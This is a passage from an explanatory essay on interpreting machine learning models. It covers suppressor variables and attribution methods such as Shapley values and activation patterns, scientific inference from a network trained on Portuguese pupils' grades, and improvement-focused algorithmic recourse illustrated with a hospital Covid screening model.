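φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2.5) = −0.25.

Both methods give x₂ a negative value. The observational value is negative because learning x₂ after x₁ lowers the expected prediction from 2.5 to 2. The interventional value is negative because the model subtracts x₂. Neither value implies that cases with a high x₂ tend to have a low Y.

### Weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists can make this mistake when they interpret linear models of brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two recording channels that behave like x₁ and x₂. The first picks up brain activity mixed with the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best model gives them weights of 1 and −1. Anyone who took a large weight as a sign of the brain activity would wrongly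 conclude that both channels pick it up.

The channel unrelated to the target can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the second has practically none. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92, and to do so it must give the second channel twice the weight of the first.

Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. A surgeon trying to preserve a brain function needs to know where it is located, and the weights could point to the wrong tissue. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate only has to decode the brain signal accurately, and the weights are suited to that.

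Haufe and colleagues give a formula for turning the weights W of a linear model into activation patterns A, which show how strongly the extracted signal is present in each channel:

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_ŝ is that of the model's outputs. If there is only one output, each entry of A is the covariance of one input with the output, divided by the output's variance. In the example with z and d, the output has a variance of 1, and

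Cov(x₁, Ŷ) = Cov(z + d, z) = 1

Cov(x₂, Ŷ) = Cov(d, z) = 0.

The weights (1, −1) therefore become the pattern (1, 0).

In 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, the patterns had average correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true distribution of the signal, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights. But calculating the covariance of each channel with the target worked just as well. Researchers have since used the transformation on real recordings. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, for example, used it to identify the brain areas that contributed to decoding speech.

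Like observational Shapley values, activation patterns describe Ŷ and are a good guide to Y only if the model is good. For example, the weaker model Ŷ = x₁/2 ignores x₂, so its output still contains some of the disturbance and has a covariance of ½ with x₂. The pattern therefore assigns x₂ a positive value even though this model doesn't use it, whereas it assigns x₂ zero in the model that does. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in the output will show up in the pattern, and advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting it.

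### Which methods give credit to a suppressor

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) studied many popular explanation methods on a classification problem with two features, one informative and one a suppressor. They derived a formula for each method's result under the best possible classifier. The table applies five of these methods to the example above. For methods that explain a single case, it uses x₁ = 5, x₂ = 3.

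| Method | What it measures | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Average prediction after setting this input to its value in every case | 5 | −3 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in mean squared error after shuffling this input among the cases | 4 | 2 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Change in this input in the smallest overall change that brings the prediction to 0 | −1 | +1 |
| M-plot | Average prediction among cases that have this value | 2.5 | 0 |
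| Activation pattern | Covariance of this input with the prediction | 1 | 0 |

Both versions of SHAP give the suppressor credit. So do integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to an input along a path from a baseline, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the model's predictions around one case.

Wilming and colleagues say that the methods that give x₂ zero succeed because they use the correlations in the training data. This cannot be the whole reason, because observational Shapley values use the correlations too and do not give zero. The M-plot and the activation pattern give zero because they relate the prediction to one feature at a time. The other methods either change x₂ while x₁ stays the same or measure what x₂ adds to x₁.

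Shapley values can also divide up a model's R², the share of the variance in Y that it explains. Wilming and colleagues list this among the methods that give a suppressor zero, but their formulas show that it does so only if one calculates every value from the full model. The method's inventors intended a new model to be fitted for each set of features. In the example, x₁ alone explains half the variance, x₂ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it, so x₁ gets a share of ¾ and x₂ gets ¼. A suppressor can therefore get a nonzero share even when one is explaining how well Y can be predicted.

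### A criterion for correct explanations

Wilming, Budding, Müller and Haufe proposed a stricter rule in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). A feature counts as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. The 2024 paper by Haufe and colleagues calls this the statistical association property. A method has the property if

feature j receives non-zero importance ⇒ xⱼ and Y are not independent.

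They regard it as necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of XAI. People use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, discover risk factors and choose treatments. A doctor may reject a good model after seeing that it relies on something unrelated to the disease, and a scientist may spend years investigating a suppressor.

Their hiring example shows why the distinction matters. The weight a model gives to an applicant's sex does not show how the model is using that feature. The model may be exploiting a link between sex and measured work performance, or it may be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from some other feature, which makes its output less dependent on sex.

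Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers develop the methods. Researchers typically invent an algorithm first and then treat its output as the definition of importance, which leaves no independent standard of correctness. A common test is to remove the features that a method rates highly and check whether the model gets worse. Removing x₂ does make the model worse, so a method that gives it credit passes. Like Freiesleben and König, Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start from what users need to know, and they add that researchers must formulate this as a formal problem before designing a method.

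However, the statistical association property is the wrong standard for some of those needs. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses so they can remove the rest. A developer who removed x₂ because it had no association with Y would raise the mean squared error from 0 to ½, even after refitting the model. If the second instrument failed and read 0, the prediction would rise from 2 to 5. The interventional value of −3 is a correct answer for someone who wants to explain Ŷ in terms of the model's inputs.

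Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In a nearly identical example, they point out that the model's output does not respond to changes in x₂. This is true when the disturbance d changes, because raising d by 1 raises both readings by 1 and leaves the prediction the same. But raising only the model input x₂ by 1 lowers the prediction by 1. The disagreement disappears once we specify whether we are changing X or X_in.

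### Tests on images

Activation patterns in their original form apply only to linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend them to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a linear surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original around one case, and then calculates how each feature varies with the surrogate's output among similar cases in the training data. They use the surrogate's output instead of the true label because the label "would explain the task, not the model f".

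Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which block shapes determined the class. In some images, neighbouring pixels shared noise, so background pixels could act as suppressors. PatternLocal usually identified the shapes better than the other explanation methods when the task was non-linear. But when the shapes moved and rotated against shared noise, two simple edge-detecting filters did as well or better, even though they do not use the model. The researchers also tuned every method's settings using the correct explanations, which are not available for real models.

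Suppressors may not be the main problem with explanations of images. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs. For one group of networks, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to identify the animal. For another group, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative and could act as a suppressor. A third group was trained on images without the watermark.

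The first group learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished the animals. Yet across five attribution methods, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in the importance assigned to it. Its visibility in the test image explained 42 to 72 per cent, depending on the method and the networks compared.

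This evidence also counts against the defence that attributions are at least correct about Ŷ, though not conclusively, because a watermark can influence a network that learned nothing useful from it. Clark and colleagues got stronger evidence when they reversed the brightness coding, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, and trained new networks that were about as accurate as before. Two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark, whereas before they had given it more.

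### Relevant alone or relevant given the other predictors

"Relevant to the target" can mean associated with Y by itself or associated with Y once the other predictors are known. The suppressor is relevant only in the second sense. We learn nothing about Y from x₂ alone, but if we know that x₁ = 5, then x₂ = 3 implies that Y = 2, and x₂ = 1 implies that Y = 4. Wilming and colleagues note this conditional dependence themselves. Conversely, if two features are always equal, each may be strongly associated with Y, but neither adds information about Y once we know the other.

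The statistical association property requires relevance in the first sense, so it can exclude too many features. Suppose two independent features are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and Y is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with Y, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to assign both features zero importance. This is awkward for a proposal meant to help science, because Haufe and colleagues themselves suggest that XAI might help discover diseases that depend on complex interactions between genes.

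Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that judging features one at a time is not enough. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and on random noise U:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

Carbohydrates are a suppressor. A high blood sugar reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast, so ordinary observational Shapley values make carbohydrates appear to lower the risk of diabetes. The mistake can also affect a feature that is informative by itself. In a second simulation, a high body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values are negative because of how it combines with two measures of blood sugar.

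Martin and Haufe change the calculation so that one observes the feature of interest but intervenes on the others. The contribution of feature j, given a set S of other features, becomes

E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

If somebody sets the glucose level artificially, it is no longer evidence of diabetes, and knowing what the patient ate for breakfast cannot change how we interpret it. Carbohydrates therefore get a value of zero, and glucose gets the credit for the improvement that comes from knowing about breakfast. Unlike a strict test of each feature alone, the new values still credit both features when Y is their product.

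In the example with z and d, if x₂ is the disturbance itself, the same calculation gives x₁ a value of 2.25 and x₂ a value of 0. These values do not add up to the prediction of 2, so unlike ordinary Shapley values, they do not divide the prediction between the features. Calculating them also requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that a correct diagram is usually difficult to obtain and often takes expert knowledge.

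## School grades in Portugal: explaining the target by its predictors

In scientific inference, researchers want to explain the target Y by the predictors X, and they use the prediction Ŷ only as a means to that end. Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) propose a procedure for this in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* and try it on a small example, the relationship between pupils' grades in mathematics and their grades in Portuguese.

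The data come from Cortez and Silva, who combined school reports and questionnaires from two public schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal in 2005 and 2006. Their mathematics file has 395 records, with grades on a scale from 0 to 20 and about 30 other variables such as age, absences, weekly study time and parents' education.

### A line and a network

The simplest model uses only the Portuguese grade, X_p:

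Ŷ = 10.46 + 0.77 × (X_p − 12.55)

A pupil with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, has an expected mathematics grade of 10.46. The expected mathematics grade rises by 0.77 for each further point in Portuguese, so a pupil with 15 in Portuguese has a predicted mathematics grade of about 12.3. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how much the estimates might vary from sample to sample, are 10.05 to 10.88 for the 10.46 and 0.63 to 0.91 for the 0.77.

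The line predicts poorly. Its mean squared error on pupils not used to fit it is 16.0, or a typical error of 4 points. Freiesleben and colleagues then trained a three-layer neural network on all the features, and the mean squared error fell to 8.9, or a typical error of about 3 points. Part of the gain came from using more features, since a linear model with all of them has a mean squared error of 12.4, about halfway between the two.

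The network's weights have no meaning comparable to that of 0.77. A network with just two weights, a and b, is enough to show why:

Ŷ = b × max(a × X_p, 0)

When a is positive, raising it raises the prediction if b is positive and lowers it if b is negative. When a is negative, the output is 0 and a small change in a does nothing. Doubling a and halving b leaves every prediction the same, so we could not determine from any data about pupils whether a is 1 or 2. The first layer of the real network has 961 weights, and the effect of each depends on the others in this way.

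Freiesleben and colleagues call a model "elementwise representational" if each of its variables, relations and parameters stands for something in the phenomenon. The linear model qualifies, apart from the random noise term that statisticians add to it. Some researchers hope to find similar meaning in the individual units of a neural network, but Freiesleben and colleagues think this won't work for scientific inference, partly because one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

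### Reading the model as a whole

Their alternative is to interpret the whole function from inputs to prediction. Statistical theory tells us what this function would be if training succeeded perfectly. For a model trained to minimise squared error, the best possible function is

m(X) = E[Y | X],

the average mathematics grade among pupils who share all the predictors X. Minimising the absolute error would give the median grade instead, and a classifier trained with the usual "cross-entropy" loss would give the probability of each class. A good network therefore approximates a definite fact about the pupils, even though none of its weights does.

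A **property descriptor** is a calculation that extracts such a fact from the whole model. It must give the correct answer to a question about the phenomenon when applied to the optimal predictor m. Many existing explanation methods fail this requirement because their inventors designed them to audit models.

In the 2022 preprint, Freiesleben and colleagues describe the difference between audit and scientific inference as one of attitude. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against known facts, the law or ethical norms, while a scientist trusts it and hopes to learn something new from it. Scientists still need audits, because they should not learn from a model before somebody has checked it.

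### From the question to a curve

The procedure has five steps in the preprint, condensed to four in the version published in 2024. The researcher first writes the question as a statistical quantity, here the average mathematics grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade, E[Y | X_p].

The next step is to find out whether a perfect model could answer the question. If it could not, there is no point in asking an imperfect one. The difficulty here is that m uses every predictor and the question mentions only one. The tower rule of probability solves it. The rule states that one can calculate an average directly, or first calculate averages within subgroups and then average those, weighting each subgroup by its size:

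E[Y | X_p] = E[ E[Y | X] | X_p ] = E[ m(X) | X_p ]

So the answer is the average of m's predictions over the pupils who have that Portuguese grade. To compute it, one needs to know both m and how the other predictors are distributed among those pupils.

As an invented example, suppose half the pupils have a grade of 8 in Portuguese, half have 16, and the only other predictor is study time.

| Portuguese grade | Study time | Share of pupils with this Portuguese grade | m(X) |
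|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Short | 80% | 7 |
| 8 | Long | 20% | 10 |
| 16 | Short | 20% | 9 |
| 16 | Long | 80% | 12 |

For pupils who got 8 in Portuguese, the expected mathematics grade is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6. For those who got 16, it is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.4.

The third step is to design the descriptor, by putting any trained model f in the place of m:

g(f)(x_p) = E[ f(X) | X_p = x_p ]

Freiesleben and colleagues require a descriptor to be continuous, so that a model close to the optimal one gives an answer close to the correct one. Plotting this descriptor for every value of x_p gives the conditional partial dependence plot, or M-plot. In the earlier example, the M-plot attributed nothing to the suppressor variable.

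In the fourth step, the researcher estimates the curve from the available records by averaging the network's predictions over the pupils with each Portuguese grade. Some grades are rare, so Freiesleben and colleagues added six copies of the data, each with every Portuguese grade shifted up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. They justify this by noting that pupils have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. The added copies let them give an estimate even for a grade of 3, which no pupil in the data received.

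Because the grades are shifted, a pupil who really had 9 in Portuguese also counts towards the estimate for 12, with a changed grade but the same study habits. If study habits differ between pupils with 9 and pupils with 12, the curve no longer answers the question exactly.

### Ordinary partial dependence

The ordinary partial dependence plot, which is much more common, takes its average over everybody:

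PD(x_p) = E[ f(x_p, X_rest) ]

X_rest stands for all the other predictors. In Shapley value terms, the ordinary plot shows the interventional expectation, with every pupil's Portuguese grade set to x_p, while the conditional plot shows the observational expectation. In the invented example, half of all pupils study for a short time, so the ordinary plot gives 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5 for a Portuguese grade of 8 and 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 12 = 10.5 for a grade of 16. The difference is 2 points, compared with 3.8 in the conditional plot.

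An auditor would want to know about the 2 points, because they show how strongly the model responds to this one input. The answer to the researcher's question is 3.8 points. Pupils with 16 in Portuguese do that much better in mathematics on average, partly because more of them study for a long time.

Like interventional Shapley values, the ordinary plot can average over unrealistic combinations when predictors depend on each other, a problem that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou demonstrate in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). It can still describe the world. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) defines the plot's "ground truth" as the curve obtained by applying the same calculation to the true function E[Y | X]. In the invented example, all four combinations occur, and the 2 points are a fact about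 pupils. Among those who study equally long, the ones with 16 in Portuguese do 2 points better in mathematics. Readers need to know whether a plot shows a fact about the model or about the world, and descriptions of the method often blur this. For example, *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), a guide to applying such methods, defines partial dependence as the marginal effect of features "on the target variable". But the plot averages Ŷ, so it describes Y only as well as the model does.

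### How far to trust the curve

In the conditional plot for the Portuguese schools, mathematics grades rise with Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17, and the curve is nearly flat outside that range. Few pupils scored below 8, so the curve is less certain there. The last of the five steps is to quantify the uncertainty.

There are two sources of error. The model error is the difference between the curve for the optimal predictor and the curve for the trained network. The estimation error arises because the researcher averages the network's predictions over a limited number of pupils. Averaging over more pupils would reduce the estimation error but not the model error.

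Freiesleben and colleagues drew one confidence band for estimation error alone and another for estimation and model error together. The combined band is much wider, so most of the uncertainty comes from the model. For Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, the combined band is narrow enough that they are "very confident" in the relationship. Below 8 and above 17, it is so wide that the true average may be far from the curve.

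Measuring model error requires retraining the model repeatedly, because a single network cannot show how much it would have changed if it had been trained on other pupils. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends retraining to anyone who wants to learn about the target and not just about one model. Molnar and colleagues tried it on 1,599 wines, using random forests (models that average many decision trees) to predict quality from chemical measurements. The band around the curve for alcohol was wider for 15 retrained forests than for a single forest, especially for very weak and very strong wines. Retraining can also make a result clearer. Alcohol and sulphates seemed almost equally important in a single forest, but alcohol was clearly more important over all 15.

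Researchers rarely have 15 separate datasets, so they draw 15 overlapping samples from one. The resulting models resemble each other too much, and the band comes out too narrow. Molnar and colleagues measured the problem in simulations with 10,000 repetitions. Bands that should have contained the right value 95 per cent of the time contained it only 33 to 59 per cent of the time. They therefore recommend a corrected variance,

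V = (1/k + n_test/n_train) × s²,

where k is the number of retrained models, s² is the variance among their curves at a given point, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of cases used for testing and training. With 15 models and 63 per cent of the data used for training, the correction makes the band about three times as wide. It raised the coverage to between 80 and 98 per cent. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025), a study of explanations based on incomplete data, notes that the correction improves matters even though its assumptions often fail in practice.

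A harder problem is that the "right value" in these simulations was the average curve the learning algorithm would produce over many fresh datasets. That average need not be the truth. The expected squared model error has two parts:

(true value − average over training sets)² + variance over training sets

Retraining reveals only the variance. Straight lines fitted to a U-shaped relationship, for example, will be close to each other but all wrong. The combined band, and with it any confidence about the range from 8 to 17, is therefore valid only if the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that its models are correct on average. In the preprint, Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption "strong and unfortunately not testable". It is often false, since many algorithms are designed to allow some bias to make their predictions more stable. In the published version, Freiesleben and colleagues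 mention techniques for reducing the bias, but they did not apply them to the grades.

### Whether the question needed a network

The researcher could have skipped the network and averaged the pupils' actual mathematics grades for each grade in Portuguese. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that one can estimate the conditional plot directly from the data, and that they have not shown their approach to be the best.

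The fall in error from 16.0 to 8.9 does not settle the question, because the network has more information about each pupil than the line has, and the question is about pupils for whom we know only the Portuguese grade. Even the true curve E[Y | X_p] would give large errors for individual pupils, because pupils with the same Portuguese grade differ in mathematics. A straight line could not have shown the flattening at both ends, but the band there is too wide to confirm it.

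Studying the target indirectly, through a model, makes more sense in other circumstances. A scientist may have access to a powerful model but not to its training data, or may already have built a model for prediction and want further insight with little extra work. The preprint adds cases in which X is easy to collect but Y is expensive to measure or lies in the future, so a model can fill in the missing values of Y.

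Some questions also involve all the predictors at once, such as whether the Portuguese grade contains information about mathematics that study time, absences, parents' education and the other features do not. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this with conditional feature importance, which replaces the Portuguese grades with others that are plausible given the rest of each pupil's record and measures how much the prediction error increases. If the other features already contained all the relevant information, the error would not increase. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the increase did not include zero, which suggests that the Portuguese grade adds information, although 90 per cent is a weaker standard than the 95 per cent used for the curve.

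Freiesleben and colleagues match other existing methods to questions in the same way:

| Question about the pupils | Method |
|---|---|
| What mathematics grade should we expect, given only the Portuguese grade? | Conditional partial dependence plot |
| How much worse could we predict without the Portuguese grade, knowing everything else? | Conditional feature importance |
| How much does the Portuguese grade improve predictions, averaged over all sets of other features we might know? | SAGE, which applies Shapley values to accuracy |
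| How does one pupil's expected grade vary with study time, if the other features stay the same? | Individual conditional expectation curve |
| Which realistic kinds of pupil have the highest expected grade? | Patient rule induction |

They argue that two methods which estimate the same quantity must converge as the data grow, so methods whose results continue to differ must be estimating different quantities. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) have since written a guide to what the various measures of feature importance mean and which to use for scientific inference.

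### Tutoring in Portuguese

A head teacher might see the curve and wonder whether tutoring pupils in Portuguese would improve their mathematics. The curve cannot show this, because it describes pupils who already have different Portuguese grades. Those with higher grades may do better in mathematics because they study more, or for some other reason that tutoring would not affect. The descriptors reveal only associations, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, and on Woodward's interventionist account an association alone would not explain the mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues claim only that scientific inference provides a basis for explanations.

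A causal conclusion requires causal assumptions. Suppose that in the invented example study time affects both grades, skill in Portuguese also helps with mathematics, and nothing else affects either grade. Then raising a pupil's Portuguese grade from 8 to 16 would raise the expected mathematics grade by 2 points, as in the ordinary partial dependence plot. The 3.8 points in the conditional plot would be an overestimate, because they include the effect of study time. In general, the ordinary plot shows a causal effect if the model is optimal and the other predictors satisfy the "backdoor criterion", which requires them to account for the common causes of X_p and Y and to include no effects of X_p. The ordinary plot can therefore suit a causal question about the world as well as an audit, provided someone knows enough about the causes. It is doubtful that it does so for the real data, because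 general reasoning ability presumably affects both grades and the file does not record it.

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman is more hopeful about models built specifically for causal inference, but he agrees that standard predictive models do not support the same inferences.

### The evidence that links a model to the world

The network remains unreadable throughout this procedure. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that this matters less than people think. She thinks our understanding of a phenomenon is limited mainly by **link uncertainty**, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

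Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences, without racist institutions. It doesn't show whether segregation in real cities did arise that way, and limited evidence about people's actual preferences came only years later. That evidence improved our understanding of segregation in a way that knowing how somebody had programmed the model, or whether they had used a computer at all, would not have.

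Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the model can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- "Deep patient" predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only the development of disease.
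- One classifies people as gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. Its developers offered the results as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Sullivan considers this link the most uncertain of the three.

Since the opacity is the same in each case, she concludes that the difference in understanding must come from the links.

The researcher wants to know about skill in language and mathematics but uses grades as a substitute. The grades therefore have their own link uncertainty, which no confidence band includes. If one of the two schools marked more generously in both subjects, the grades would be associated even if the skills were not. The pupils also come from one region in two particular years.

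The link may not be so separate from the model, because judging whether it holds may first require knowing what the model relies on. Schelling chose his rule and could state it in a sentence, but nobody can state the rule a network acquires in training. In the pneumonia project, for example, doctors could attribute the asthma pattern to intensive care only after a readable rule had revealed it. Sullivan's comparison shows that links matter when opacity stays the same, but not that reducing the opacity would be useless.

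In a later article, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan treats machine learning models as highly idealised toy models, much like Schelling's checkerboard. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, challenges this part of the account and treats them as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without giving the mechanism behind them. The grade network fits that description well because it captures how grades go together and contains no hypothesis about how anyone learns mathematics. Its link to the schools therefore depends mostly on how accurately it predicts.

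Sullivan has also come to give transparency a larger role. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that the more harm a mistaken conclusion could do, the more external evidence and transparency a model needs. By that standard, an opaque network may be acceptable for studying school grades but not for deciding which pneumonia patients to send home.

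## Advice to rejected applicants: changing the prediction or changing the outcome

People rejected because of a model's prediction often want to know what they could do to be accepted next time. Computer scientists call such advice algorithmic recourse. Like the question about tutoring in Portuguese, it concerns the effects of an action, which may change the prediction Ŷ, the outcome Y or both.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that admits visitors without a recent Covid test only if a model predicts that they are not infected. In their invented data, 91 per cent of vaccinated visitors and 9 per cent of unvaccinated visitors are free of infection, and symptoms match infection in 95 per cent of cases. A logistic regression fitted to 2,000 simulated visitors gives roughly

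log(f / (1 − f)) = −4.3 + 3.7V + 5.1S

Here f is the predicted probability that the visitor is free of infection, V is 1 for a vaccinated visitor, and S is 1 for a visitor without symptoms. The hospital lets in anyone whose f is at least 0.5.

An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms has a score of about 1 per cent. Cough drops that hide the symptoms raise the score to 69 per cent, so the visitor gets in, but is just as likely to be infected as before. Vaccination lowers the risk of infection, and the symptoms and the score change as a result. The example ignores that a vaccine doesn't cure an existing infection. König and colleagues call a favourable prediction "acceptance", a favourable change in the real outcome "improvement", and acceptance without improvement "gaming".

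### Three optimisation problems

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different prediction, for example "you would have received the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S does. To find a counterfactual explanation for a person with inputs x, one solves

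minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t,

where d measures the distance between two sets of inputs and t is the decision threshold.

This advice treats each input as something an applicant can change separately. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2021), Freiesleben points out that a loan applicant may need five years to raise her salary, and the bank may then reject her because of her age.

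Causal recourse replaces the new inputs x′ with an action a that the person can carry out, and takes account of the action's effects on other features. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, require the average score after the action to exceed 0.5 by a safety margin. König and colleagues restate this as a probability so that they can compare methods:

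minimise cost(a) subject to P(Ŷ_after = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ c

The cost is the effort the action takes, Ŷ_after = 1 means the person's new score reaches t, and c is the required confidence level, such as 0.95.

Improvement-focused recourse, the method König and colleagues propose, differs by a single symbol:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y_after = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ c

In the hospital example, hiding symptoms with cough drops has a cost of 0.1 and vaccination has a cost of 0.5. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse both recommend cough drops, which have the lower cost and are enough to change the prediction Ŷ. Improvement-focused recourse recommends vaccination, because cough drops have no effect on the outcome Y.

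There are two ways to estimate the probabilities. The simpler one uses the average effect among similar people and requires only a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. In the hospital example, it gives vaccination a 91 per cent chance of success. The other also uses what can be inferred from a person's own record about hidden influences, and requires the exact equations that link the variables. In the example, an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms is almost certainly not one of the rare people for whom the vaccine wouldn't work, so the individual estimate is about 99.5 per cent.

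### Improvement and acceptance in four simulations

König and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people each. They wrote the equations behind the data, so they could calculate what would happen to each person who followed the advice. Two datasets are abstract and have three features each. In one, all three features cause Y, and in the other, Y causes one of the features. The third dataset is about programmers' skill, and the fourth is modelled on a real Covid screening tool.

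The table gives average results for individual estimates with c = 0.95. Counterfactual explanations don't use this setting. The column "Another model" shows how many people would also be accepted by a model retrained on the same data with similar accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | Improved | Accepted | Another model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
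| | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Causes and an effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programmer skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
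| Covid screening | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programmer dataset, experience and education make people more skilled, and skilled people are more active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to applicants' GitHub profiles, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code). Every applicant who made these changes was accepted, but practically none became more skilled. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. The difference in effort between these recommendations partly reflects the weights König and colleagues chose, which were 5 for each unit of education or experience and 0.0001 for each extra commit.

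In the dataset that contains only causes of the outcome, applicants cannot game the model, but fewer than half of those who followed advice aimed at changing the prediction, Ŷ, improved. The easiest way to be accepted is to score just above 0.5, and in an accurate model such a score means roughly an even chance of a good outcome.

The paper's main text describes improvement rates "close to zero" wherever gaming is worthwhile, but the appendix tables show rates of 17 to 25 per cent in the dataset with causes and an effect, across all versions of the two methods. The main text also calls advice aimed at Ŷ unlikely to work with another model, but in the tables such models still accepted most people, and for Covid screening retraining made almost no difference.

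### Why improvement usually brings acceptance

Improvement-focused recourse doesn't require the model to accept the applicant. König and colleagues considered adding that requirement, but it would rule out helpful advice whenever the model's prediction doesn't reflect the improvement, so they derive a guarantee instead.

Let g be the probability of improvement, and suppose that the average score of people who have followed the advice equals g. Let η be the share of them whose score is above the threshold t. Those scores can be at most 1, and the remaining scores can be at most t, so

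g ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t,

and therefore

η ≥ (g − t) / (1 − t).

With g = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so at least 90 per cent of the people who follow the advice will be accepted. With g = 0.75 the guarantee drops to 50 per cent, although the actual acceptance rate can be much higher.

For group estimates, an ordinary model satisfies the assumption about the average score if the model is optimal, the advice changes only causes of Y, no hidden factor affects several variables at once, and the people still resemble cases in the training data. Cough drops violate the assumption because they raise an unvaccinated visitor's score to 69 per cent but leave the chance that the visitor is uninfected at about half a per cent.

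An ordinary model may not be enough for individual estimates, even if the advice changes only causes, because its inputs don't include what the person was like before. König and colleagues therefore construct a predictor that also uses the person's earlier record and the action taken. In their experiments, the ordinary model also accepted people reliably.

### When many people follow the advice

Suppose that everyone the hospital turned away takes cough drops and comes back. The model had classified 95 per cent of these people correctly, but now it classifies only 5 per cent of them correctly. König and colleagues retrained it on 2,000 of the original records and 2,000 records from after people had followed the advice. The scores, calculated from the rounded weights, are:

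| Visitor | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, symptoms | 1% | 1% |
| Vaccinated, symptoms | 35% | 33% |
| Unvaccinated, no symptoms | 69% | 18% |
| Vaccinated, no symptoms | 99% | 93% |

Having no symptoms is no longer enough to get an unvaccinated visitor in, so the cough drops now work only for people who had already been vaccinated, about 13 per cent of those turned away.

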